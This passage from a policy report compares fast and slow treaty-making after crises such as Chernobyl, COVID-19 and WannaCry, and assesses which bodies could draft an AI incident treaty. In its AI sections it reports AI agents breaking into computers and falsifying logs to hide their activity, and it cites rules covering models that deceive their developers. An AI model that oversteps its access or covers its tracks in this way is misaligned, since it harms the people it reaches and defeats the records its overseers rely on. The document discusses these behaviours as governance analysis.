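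WHO's members also adopted amendments to the health regulations in June 2024, after COVID-19. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for all members except those that had rejected them, such as the United States. The new treaty followed the same pandemic and had the same secretariat, but amending the regulations was much faster because they already existed and silence counted as consent.

National interests seem to explain the slow pandemic treaty at least as well as WHO's weakness does. On this reading, WHO had the staff, the membership and the legal powers, but governments competed for vaccines, and the United States and China argued over where the virus had come from. Wilkinson and colleagues instead blame WHO's weakness, writing in their Chatham House paper that COVID-19 found "no institutional foundations to empower" because WHO had no means of enforcement and had already lost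 strength. Lack of enforcement powers cannot be the whole explanation, because the IAEA had no power to enforce reactor safety in 1986 either. The explanation also risks being circular, since no case can count against it if people call an institution strong when a treaty follows and weak when none does.

### Fast treaties without a host

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Between 15 and 25 July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow agreed on the text of a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their governments signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. The IAEA already existed, but the three governments gave it no part in the negotiations or in the treaty, and they kept the official copies themselves.

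Ten days was enough because most of the work had been done five years earlier. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how well a network of stations could detect nuclear explosions. Diplomats then spent several years negotiating a full test ban but failed, mainly because they could not agree on inspections to check for underground tests. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August 1962 the American and British governments proposed a draft that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected it, but the Moscow negotiators could work from it a year later. Each side could detect the remaining kinds of test from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

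These talks produced a draft, an agreed vocabulary and a shared sense of what instruments could detect, which a technical institution would otherwise provide. This was possible partly because so few states had to agree. France and China did not take part in the talks, and neither joined the treaty.

The landmine treaty involved far more states and did not follow a single sudden shock. Mines had been killing and maiming civilians for decades in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. The existing forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, worked by consensus, and in May 1996 its members agreed only to restrict how armies use mines. That October, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many of the diplomats in the room by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

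Governments and campaigners then shared out the work of an institution among themselves:

- Austria wrote the draft and revised it as comments came in.
- Austria, Germany, Belgium and Norway took turns hosting meetings.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose surgeons treated the wounded, supplied medical and legal expertise. A coalition of campaign groups kept up public pressure.
- Canada's deadline set the timetable.
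- In Oslo, where the final negotiations took place, a two-thirds vote could settle disputes, so no single country could block the text.

The Oslo conference adopted the treaty in September 1997, after the United States had failed to win exceptions for its own mines. In December, 122 states signed it, and it entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. The organisers could move fast because they did not wait for the countries that held the most mines. Going ahead without them was sensible for a mine ban, which could help Cambodia or Angola even if Washington and Moscow stayed out, and might in time make mines hard for anyone to justify. It would have been a poor choice to leave the Soviet Union out of a treaty requiring states to report nuclear accidents.

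The old forum has the same difficulty with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The members agreed only to keep working on a possible framework until 2028, with no guarantee that it will be binding. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did with mines, but probably without some of the most important military powers.

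### When no competent body exists

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which encrypted files and demanded payment to release them, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted hospitals across England and cost the National Health Service £92 million and, by one estimate, about $8 billion worldwide. Investigators later traced it to a group linked to North Korea. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the limited international response on the lack of an institution with jurisdiction.

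That is probably part of the explanation, but there are others. Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability two months before the attack, and a researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address, so many governments could reasonably treat the attack as a failure to update computers. The attackers had also used a tool reportedly developed by the US National Security Agency, and a treaty on such tools would have restricted several of the states needed to write it. Governments also had some forum for discussion. A UN group of government experts was already discussing how international law applies in cyberspace, but it broke up in June 2017, a month after WannaCry, without agreeing on a report. The group had no technical secretariat like the IAEA's, but its members disagreed mainly over law and politics, which engineers could not have settled.

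States concluded the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without any organisation to check compliance. In the early 1990s government experts studied possible ways to verify compliance, and from 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and a new organisation to carry them out. By the spring of 2001 their chairman had produced a complete draft of about two hundred pages.

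In July the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. That autumn someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The shock might have revived the draft, but in December the United States asked the other parties to end the negotiations. The parties had a text, years of expert work and then a crisis, but they still failed to agree because the most powerful party did not want the protocol. The lack of a standing body was not the obstacle, since the protocol would have created one.

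### What explains 1986

The table puts these cases side by side. For the test ban the months run to signature, and for the other treaties to adoption.

| Starting point | Expert body used | What states had to accept | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA | Warn others; agree terms for help | Two treaties | 5 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA | General principles of reactor safety | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 98 |
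| Global alert on SARS, March 2003 | WHO | Report a much wider range of outbreaks | Binding regulations | 26 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | IAEA | Compulsory outside reviews | Voluntary plan | 6 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | IAEA | Stricter objectives for old reactors | Declaration | 47 |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | WHO | Share pathogens and the products made from them | Agreement not yet open for signature | 64 |
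| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | None | Test only underground | Treaty | 9 |
| Ottawa conference, October 1996 | None | Give up anti-personnel mines | Treaty without the main military powers | 11 |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | None | No specific proposal | No treaty | |
| Negotiating mandate on biological weapons, September 1994 | None | Visits to laboratories | Talks collapsed in 2001 | |

The duties a treaty imposes predict how quickly states agree to it better than the presence of an expert body does. The IAEA offers the most convincing comparison, because the organisation stayed the same while the duties varied. Its members agreed in five months to send warnings, took eight years to agree on general safety principles, and never accepted a binding rule that would have forced them to rebuild old reactors. The test ban also fits the pattern, since states agreed only after negotiators dropped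 the part that required inspections. Ten cases cannot prove much, especially when most are remembered because they went unusually well or badly, but modest duties look like the strongest alternative explanation for the quick agreement in 1986.

Visible harm across borders surely helped too. Radioactive rain fell on countries that had no say over the Soviet reactor, whereas Three Mile Island had harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty. The worst of Fukushima's contamination stayed in Japan, which may be one reason foreign governments felt less need for a binding rule. But COVID-19 did more damage across borders than all the nuclear accidents together, so cross-border harm clearly does not produce a quick treaty by itself.

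Clear attribution seems less important than the contrast between Chernobyl and COVID-19 suggests. Nobody doubted which plant had contaminated Sweden in 1986, while the origin of COVID-19 became a quarrel between great powers. But the source of the Fukushima release was also clear, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole. Attribution probably matters most when it turns into blame, because an accused government has less reason to cooperate with its accusers.

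The effect of Soviet openness is harder to judge because there is no similar accident under a hostile Soviet government to compare. Gorbachev's government hid the accident at first but then cooperated with the IAEA, and a notification treaty without the Soviet Union would have looked rather pointless that year. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so it could cooperate through an existing institution. In this respect the institution and the politics worked together, and it may be a mistake to try to credit them separately.

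The nuclear industry's need for public trust can lead governments to adopt a treaty or to avoid one. In 1986 it gave governments with reactors a reason to show that they were acting, and a treaty duty to warn neighbours cost plant owners almost nothing. The industry needed trust just as much after Fukushima, but the proposals were expensive by then, and in 2015 its governments chose a declaration instead. An industry in this position will probably favour the cheapest way to reassure the public, which is sometimes a treaty.

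The IAEA saved governments time once they were willing to agree, though it did not create that willingness. They already had a forum, two sets of guidelines and staff who could turn these into drafts. The estimate that states would otherwise have needed years is probably too high for duties this modest. The landmine campaigners went from an invitation to an adopted text in less than a year, though their rivals stayed away. With both the Soviet Union and the United States taking part and no agreed place to meet, one to two years seems a fair guess for 1986. That would still have been a serious delay, because by the summer of 1987 public attention might have moved elsewhere and governments might have settled for less.

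The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is poor evidence that drafting would have taken longer without an existing institution, because the International Law Commission, a standing United Nations body of legal experts, prepared the draft over many years. People who cite the convention also sometimes give 1969, the year it was adopted, as the year it entered into force, which was 1980. The Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate, also under United Nations auspices. Both conventions show how long a very broad subject can take even when an institution is available, but neither shows how long it takes to build one. The three Chatham House case studies do not settle the question either, since none of those crises quickly led to a treaty.

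### How to tell early that a process will stall

Most of the slow or failed negotiations gave some warning months or years before the outcome was official. An official or campaigner following a new one could look for the following:

- The verbs weaken and the numbers disappear. In 2011 anyone who compared the second and third drafts of the action plan could see two weeks before the Board met that compulsory reviews were dead.
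- The costs fall on something that powerful members already own. Old reactors and biodefence laboratories are good examples. It is worth asking early which governments would have to spend money or open their doors, and whether the treaty would still work without them.
- The participants insist on consensus even though the rules allow a vote. States then know that they can refuse without having to persuade anyone else.
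- Someone starts drafting a declaration. In 2015 the alternative text was ready before the conference opened, and the conference itself was a formality.
- Basic definitions are still open late in the talks. At their eighth meeting, in September 2026, the health negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.
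- Missing a deadline costs nothing. A few delegations told Ramakrishnan's organisation, the Third World Network, that there was no reason to rush. That same month one of the agreement's architects was warning publicly about delay, as reported in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

No single sign is decisive. The test ban talks showed several of them for years, then succeeded within days once the negotiators narrowed the subject. Organisers who spot the signs early can likewise try cutting the text back to the duties that the reluctant governments would accept, or they can move to another forum and go ahead without those governments if the treaty would still be worth having.

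Angry threats near the end are a less reliable sign that talks will fail. Spain and Iran made such threats over nuclear weapons accidents in 1986, and the experts in Vienna still reached agreement. The dispute was only over a duty to send a warning, and one vague article was enough to settle it. A similar threat over who pays for rebuilding a hundred reactors should worry the organisers much more.

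## Which of these capacities exist for AI today

If a serious AI accident made governments willing to act, the duties they could accept fastest would probably resemble those of 1986, which were to warn one another and to set terms for help. As of December 2026, governments have several places to negotiate and a fair amount of wording to borrow, but no single body brings rival governments, technical staff and treaty lawyers together under a board that can order a draft. The table grades each of the six functions against the IAEA just before Chernobyl.

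| Function | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Membership that includes the rivals | Partial | The United States and China both belong to the UN and the main standards bodies, but China is outside the network of testing institutes |
| A procedure for a fast mandate | Weak | The UN General Assembly could order a negotiation, but no specialised AI body has a board that could |
| Technical and legal staff | Partial | National institutes employ the testers, and other organisations employ the treaty lawyers |
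| Agreed vocabulary and units | Weak | Definitions exist, but no agreed scale for how serious an incident is |
| Existing texts | Partial | Incident definitions, domestic reporting rules and one convention exist, but China helped write none of those that cover incidents across borders |
| A body to carry out the treaty | Missing | The US–China alert channel has no published procedures, and no worldwide one exists |

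### Bodies in which both powers take part

The United Nations has the widest membership and the newest AI bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two of them by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, no more than two from any country, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It summarises research for governments once a year but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI.

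American support did not last long. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese experts, but of the two governments, only China's supports it. This puts it in a weaker position than the IAEA in 1986, which both superpowers supported.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy in 2025, supports this work together with other UN agencies. It is the closest thing the UN has to an AI secretariat, but it is a coordinating office with no laboratory, no inspectors and no body of member states that could tell it to write a treaty.

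Neither the panel nor the dialogue may draft a treaty. The General Assembly could still order a negotiation, as it did for cybercrime. It set up a committee in December 2019 and adopted the resulting convention in December 2024. Those five years are a discouraging precedent, although that convention required states to change their criminal law and share evidence, which is much more than sending a warning.

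The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) comes closest among the UN's specialised agencies to having the right powers. Nearly every state belongs to it, it writes technical standards, and its conferences can revise binding regulations on telecommunications. But when it last revised them, in Dubai in 2012, 89 states signed and 55 did not, including the United States, largely because they feared the text would give governments more control over the internet. Even when both rivals belong to a technical forum, states can stop accepting it as a place to negotiate a particular subject, and AI is close enough to the internet that the same dispute could recur.

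Standards committees avoid some of that trouble because nobody has to ratify what they produce. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. American and Chinese delegations both take part, and the American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. The committee published a standard for AI terminology in 2022 and one for how organisations should manage their AI systems in 2023. Its members are national standards bodies, some of them private, and it can't host a treaty. But it could supply definitions that Chinese and American engineers have already debated, much as the IAEA's safety standards did for nuclear regulators.

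The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. It began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, which both American and Chinese officials attended. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and some 30 governments nominate advisers. The second edition came out in February 2026 without the backing of the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its writers have no mandate to draft rules. It would help treaty drafting most by giving delegates an agreed account of the science, which could spare them some argument over whether a given danger is real.

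### Bodies with more expertise and fewer rivals

Most of the people who test advanced models for governments work in AI safety institutes. Ten members formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The members test the same models together to see whether their methods give similar results.

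The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Even adjusted for inflation, that is far more than the IAEA's nuclear safety programme had before Chernobyl, so money and technical talent don't seem to be the scarcest resources. The network itself has no legal personality, no board and no treaty lawyers. Its members are national agencies that take instructions from their own governments.

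Governments also give their AI institutes different instructions. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess foreign rivals' AI systems and represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. An agency with those instructions can compare testing methods with allies, but it would be poorly suited to host talks on a binding rule. China is not a member of the international network of these institutes. Its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a coalition of universities and research institutes rather than a single government laboratory.

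The OECD has drafted the most relevant texts. Its 2019 AI principles were the first that governments agreed on, and the G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from them the same year. Drafters of the European Union's AI Act relied on the OECD's definition of an AI system. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident and an AI hazard, which is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and in 2025 it published a common framework for reporting. The definitions and framework are the closest AI equivalent of the IAEA's 1985 guidelines, but they cover how to describe an incident, with little on when one government should notify another.

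The OECD can host treaty negotiations, but China is not a member, just as the Soviet Union was not in 1986. China still took part in the OECD-hosted talks on a 2016 tax treaty and later signed it. The United States also took part but never signed. A similar arrangement might work for a narrow subject if China had a say from the start.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is the only body here that has produced a treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law took about two years to negotiate and opened for signature in September 2024. The United States helped negotiate it and signed it under President Biden. China was not involved. The convention obliges parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, but excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that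 protect national security. It contains no duty to warn other states of an accident. A later drafter could reuse its definition of an AI system and some final clauses, but would find little in it about emergencies.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, which gives developing countries a reason to join. Whether it could host a treaty would depend on its charter. Without the United States, it would lack a major AI power, just as the network of institutes does without China.

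| Body | United States | China | May it draft or host a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts serve; government voted against the appointments | Experts serve | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Entitled to take part as a UN member | Entitled to take part as a UN member | No, but the General Assembly could order separate talks |
| UN digital technology office | UN member | UN member | Not on its own authority; it could support talks |
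| International Telecommunication Union | Member | Member | Yes, on telecommunications |
| ISO and IEC joint committee | Member | Member | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Did not back the second edition | Experts have contributed | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Member | Not a member | No |
| OECD | Member | Not a member | Yes |
| Council of Europe | Signed its AI convention | No part in the convention | Yes |
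| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a supporter | Proposed it | Depends on its charter |

The bodies that can host a treaty and those with the expertise to write a good one are mostly different, and only some of them include both rivals. They could be combined, with the General Assembly giving a mandate, OECD texts supplying the vocabulary, and the institutes lending staff. But someone would have to arrange this after the accident, whereas in 1986 the IAEA needed only a decision by its Board.

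### The US–China agreement of September 2026

US and Chinese officials held one round of direct talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no joint result. In September 2026, economic officials from both countries met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on an alert channel in those meetings (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

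Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Its main points also appear in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, but calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

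The names differ because President Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence and prefers "super intelligence". The White House fact sheet says the two leaders agreed to use his term, but the Chinese list includes no such agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that, when asked about it, the foreign ministry said China "respects the US side's wording" and all parties could keep discussing the matter. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that two days later a ministry spokesman still called the dialogue an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said China wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI.

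The difference in terms could matter if the channel ever needs a written scope, even though each government knows what the other means. Treaty drafters often accept a different name in each language, but they need a single definition. Specialists normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an accident with an ordinary commercial model would fall outside a channel for "SI incidents" if the treaty used their definition.

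The same summit also shows what the two governments do when they want a mechanism to last. They had chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment in May, and by September the Board of Trade had produced recommendations on $30 billion of goods in each direction and set up a working group on farm trade. Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The two public texts on AI state a purpose, name a month and promise a channel, but they contain no charter or working group.

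Bessent described the plan more fully on 10 November in a speech, released by the Treasury, to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents and warned that the governments "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date for the channel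 and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that both leaders thought at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (reported in Czech in iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

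The most specific result became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The public basis for this agreement is Bessent's television interview, since no written statement after the talks contained it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded it in writing.

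Otherwise the meeting produced little on AI. China said both sides had promised more cooperation, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Officials may have held the promised exchange at the meeting, but the leaders did not indicate in their remarks what it had settled. The presidents' next scheduled meeting was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

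### What the two governments have left undefined

The public texts contain no notification trigger. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other, and Bessent's speech did not clear this up. Specialists who spoke to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, before the Shenzhen meeting had different events in mind:

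- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do major damage to people or the economy. His example was a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system had launched by accident.
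- His colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

An agent that broke into a foreign server but did no damage would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A test based on what the system did would produce earlier and more frequent warnings than one based on harm, but it would be harder to defend to companies. By the time a harm-based test applied, the other country might already have the problem. The 1986 drafters compromised by including releases that had not yet crossed a border but might.

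The public texts also do not name the offices responsible. Bessent has been the channel's main American spokesman, but the Treasury does not test AI models. CAISI, which does, is part of the Commerce Department. China's foreign ministry has made the announcements on its side. Triolo told VOA that the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions, and that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

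Some of those domestic duties exist, but they do not form a system. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which has no part in diplomacy with China. Since November 2025, China has required operators of computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. This requirement covers a break-in by an AI agent, but not necessarily a model that behaves dangerously inside its developer's laboratory.

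Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That hotline was a teleprinter link, and the memorandum that established it in June 1963 had an annex listing the cable route, the equipment and how each side would supply it. The link was working ten weeks later. If the two governments wanted the AI channel as much, they could probably write an equivalent annex in a few weeks, since they could name two offices and list contacts without first understanding superintelligence.

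The United States and China may not want much more than that. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Triolo was more hopeful about the channel and thought it could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protected sensitive information.

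Even if the channel worked, it would give only two governments a place to send warnings and some practice in reading them. Other countries would have no right to those warnings, although an AI agent can reach their computers just as easily. The channel's practices and forms could still provide a starting text for a wider agreement, as the Nordic agreement of 1963 did for the IAEA's later guidelines on assistance.

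### No agreed measure of severity

In 1986, European governments set very different limits for radioactivity in milk, but the becquerel was a shared unit, so each government could see exactly how far apart the limits were. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency did not introduce a common severity scale until 1990, when the conventions had already been in force for three years. The scale has seven levels, from anomalies to major accidents.

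AI lacks both the scale and the unit. Evaluators usually measure capability, for example the share of a set of hacking tasks that a model completes. The result depends on choices such as which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how long each may last. Two laboratories can therefore report different figures for the same model without either making a mistake. The network of institutes tests models jointly to try to find and reduce these differences, but the Chinese institutions are not part of the network.

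A capability score would not settle the severity of an incident anyway. A fairly weak model can do great damage if someone connects it to a hospital's controls, and a very strong one can break out of a test and hurt nobody. Reporting rules use harm instead, and their thresholds and deadlines vary:

- The OECD's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It sets no deadline because it creates no duty.
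- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to fifteen for some other kinds of harm.
- California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its list includes certain cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

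These rules overlap enough to be useful. A treaty could adopt a short list of harms without waiting for a unit to measure AI danger, and the record of 1986 suggests that governments can accept a vague threshold. Near misses are harder. Nuclear regulators can rate one by counting how many safety barriers failed and how many remained, because engineers agree on what a reactor's barriers are. AI developers do not yet share a list of barriers, so a government wanting to play down an AI's escape from a test could say that other safeguards would have held, and an outside expert would have little basis for contradicting it.

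### Dependence on companies for access

On 28 April 1986, monitors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected contamination, the first clear sign of the Chernobyl accident outside the Soviet Union. Swedish scientists could measure it without anyone's permission, and the mixture of isotopes pointed to a reactor accident elsewhere. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

The victim of an AI accident may be the first to notice it. But a hospital or ministry that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is a human hacker or an AI agent, or whether anyone told the agent to break in. Most of the evidence is in the developer's records of what the model received, what it did and which version was running. Agents may also try to hide their activity by falsifying logs, as VOA reported they did in the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for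 sharing AI models.

Government evaluators get access to AI companies mostly by invitation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and the British institute has worked on a similar basis. Voluntary access has allowed a good deal of serious testing, but the company decides how much time the testers have and what they see, and an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may worry about not being invited back. Access to test a new model also doesn't guarantee access to the company's records after an accident, when its lawyers will be most cautious.

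Some governments also have legal powers over AI developers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if necessary, access to the models. China requires developers to pass a security assessment before they offer many types of generative AI services to the public. Neither power covers a foreign laboratory that does not sell in that market, and neither authority has to share what it learns with foreign governments.

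Models with published weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, are an exception because anyone with enough computers can test them. In September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. CAISI did not need China's permission, but Beijing had little reason to accept the conclusions of a US agency whose job includes assessing the country's rivals. The IAEA's inspectors had spent years earning acceptance in both blocs, and they carried instruments that the inspected state could check for itself.

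## Where drafting capacity for AI could be built

A government or foundation that wants something like the IAEA's drafting capacity for AI could support any of four projects: creating a new agency, expanding the role of an existing UN or standards body, turning the network of AI safety institutes into a crisis service, or starting with the United States and China and letting other countries join later. The rough estimates below are based on how long comparable bodies took, and they assume that the governments involved want the project to succeed.

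| Option | Time to set up | Likely first members | Functions it would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | 4 to 6 years | One power's partners; both powers only if their politics change | All six until it opens |
| Existing UN or standards body | About 6 months for a crisis protocol, 2 years for a new organ | Nearly all states, the United States reluctantly | A fast mandate, technical staff |
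| Network of AI institutes | 6 to 12 months for a response team, 1 to 3 years for legal powers | The present members | China's membership, a mandate, treaty lawyers |
| US–China core | 3 to 12 months, then 2 to 3 years to open it to others | Two governments | Agreed vocabulary and texts, a body that serves other states |

Most of the published debate concerns the first option, usually called an "IAEA for AI", but people who use that phrase rarely mean a body that drafts treaties.

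### Inspector or convener

Röhrlich recounts that in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating technology. Many proposals followed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Its list of the IAEA tasks that these works propose copying includes setting standards, promoting safe use, doing technical research and carrying out safeguards, but not hosting a negotiation after an accident.

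The best-known doubts also concern inspection. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the IAEA can inspect a country and report it to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. The agency's findings on Iran led to sanctions and then to the 2015 nuclear deal, which became much weaker after the United States withdrew in 2018. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI inspectorate could restrain a great power, but it has little bearing on whether a secretariat could call a meeting and write a first draft. Wasil also mentions the agency's separate emergency work, and he thinks a similar body could be useful for AI.

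Critics most often object that software is hard to inspect, but this is almost entirely a problem for an institution that inspects AI, not for one that convenes states to draft a treaty. In 1986 the IAEA helped states write a duty to report accidents without gaining any power to check the reports. An inspector would face the difficulty that a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied by anyone who obtains it. Belfield (2024) replies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training a leading model takes large physical resources. He calculates that by 2030 the largest training runs could need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His reply works for large training runs as long as progress depends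 on them, which he states as an assumption. It helps much less with a model that is already in use, or one whose weights have been stolen or published.

Disagreement about the risk makes both jobs harder, especially the inspector's, because governments have to think a danger very serious before they open their laboratories to foreigners. Belfield expected tests of new models to provide the missing evidence. Governments have tested many models since he wrote, yet the United States still declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, so evidence alone has not been enough. A convener can work with narrower agreement, since delegates who disagree about whether AI could escape human control might still agree to report an AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers. Nuclear negotiators started without a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich writes that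 states worked out such lines through long political, legal and technical negotiation, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was.

Private companies hold most of the knowledge that inspectors and treaty drafters need. Chesterman (2025) reports in *Silicon Sovereigns* that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index tracked for 2022. Around 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates now go into industry, compared with about 20 per cent two decades ago. An inspector would need the companies' weights and records, and engineers able to interpret them, while a drafter needs a few people who know what such records contain and how quickly a company could hand them over. Companies can explain that without revealing secrets, but they have an interest in saying that very little is feasible.

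The last common objection is that the IAEA was created in unusual political circumstances, which counts against any new worldwide organisation, whatever its job. Backovsky and Bryson note in *Going Nuclear?* that governments founded the agency eleven years after Hiroshima, and only after the Soviet Union had blocked the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal succeeded partly because it served American interests. In Röhrlich's account, he wanted to limit the spread of weapons, make civilian nuclear technology respectable and shape the new world order. The present US government has no such plan for AI and says it opposes global regulation. A convener therefore avoids much of the "IAEA for AI" debate, but only if it needs no founding treaty of its own.

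### A new agency

A permanent agency is nevertheless the only option that could eventually bring all six functions together. Backovsky and Bryson attribute the IAEA's success to having a secretariat partly protected from politics and to combining political and technical work in one organisation. In 2003 the IAEA's Director General told the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which the United States did not want to hear. An AI agency with similar independence could establish what happened in an accident and have some chance of being believed by both sides.

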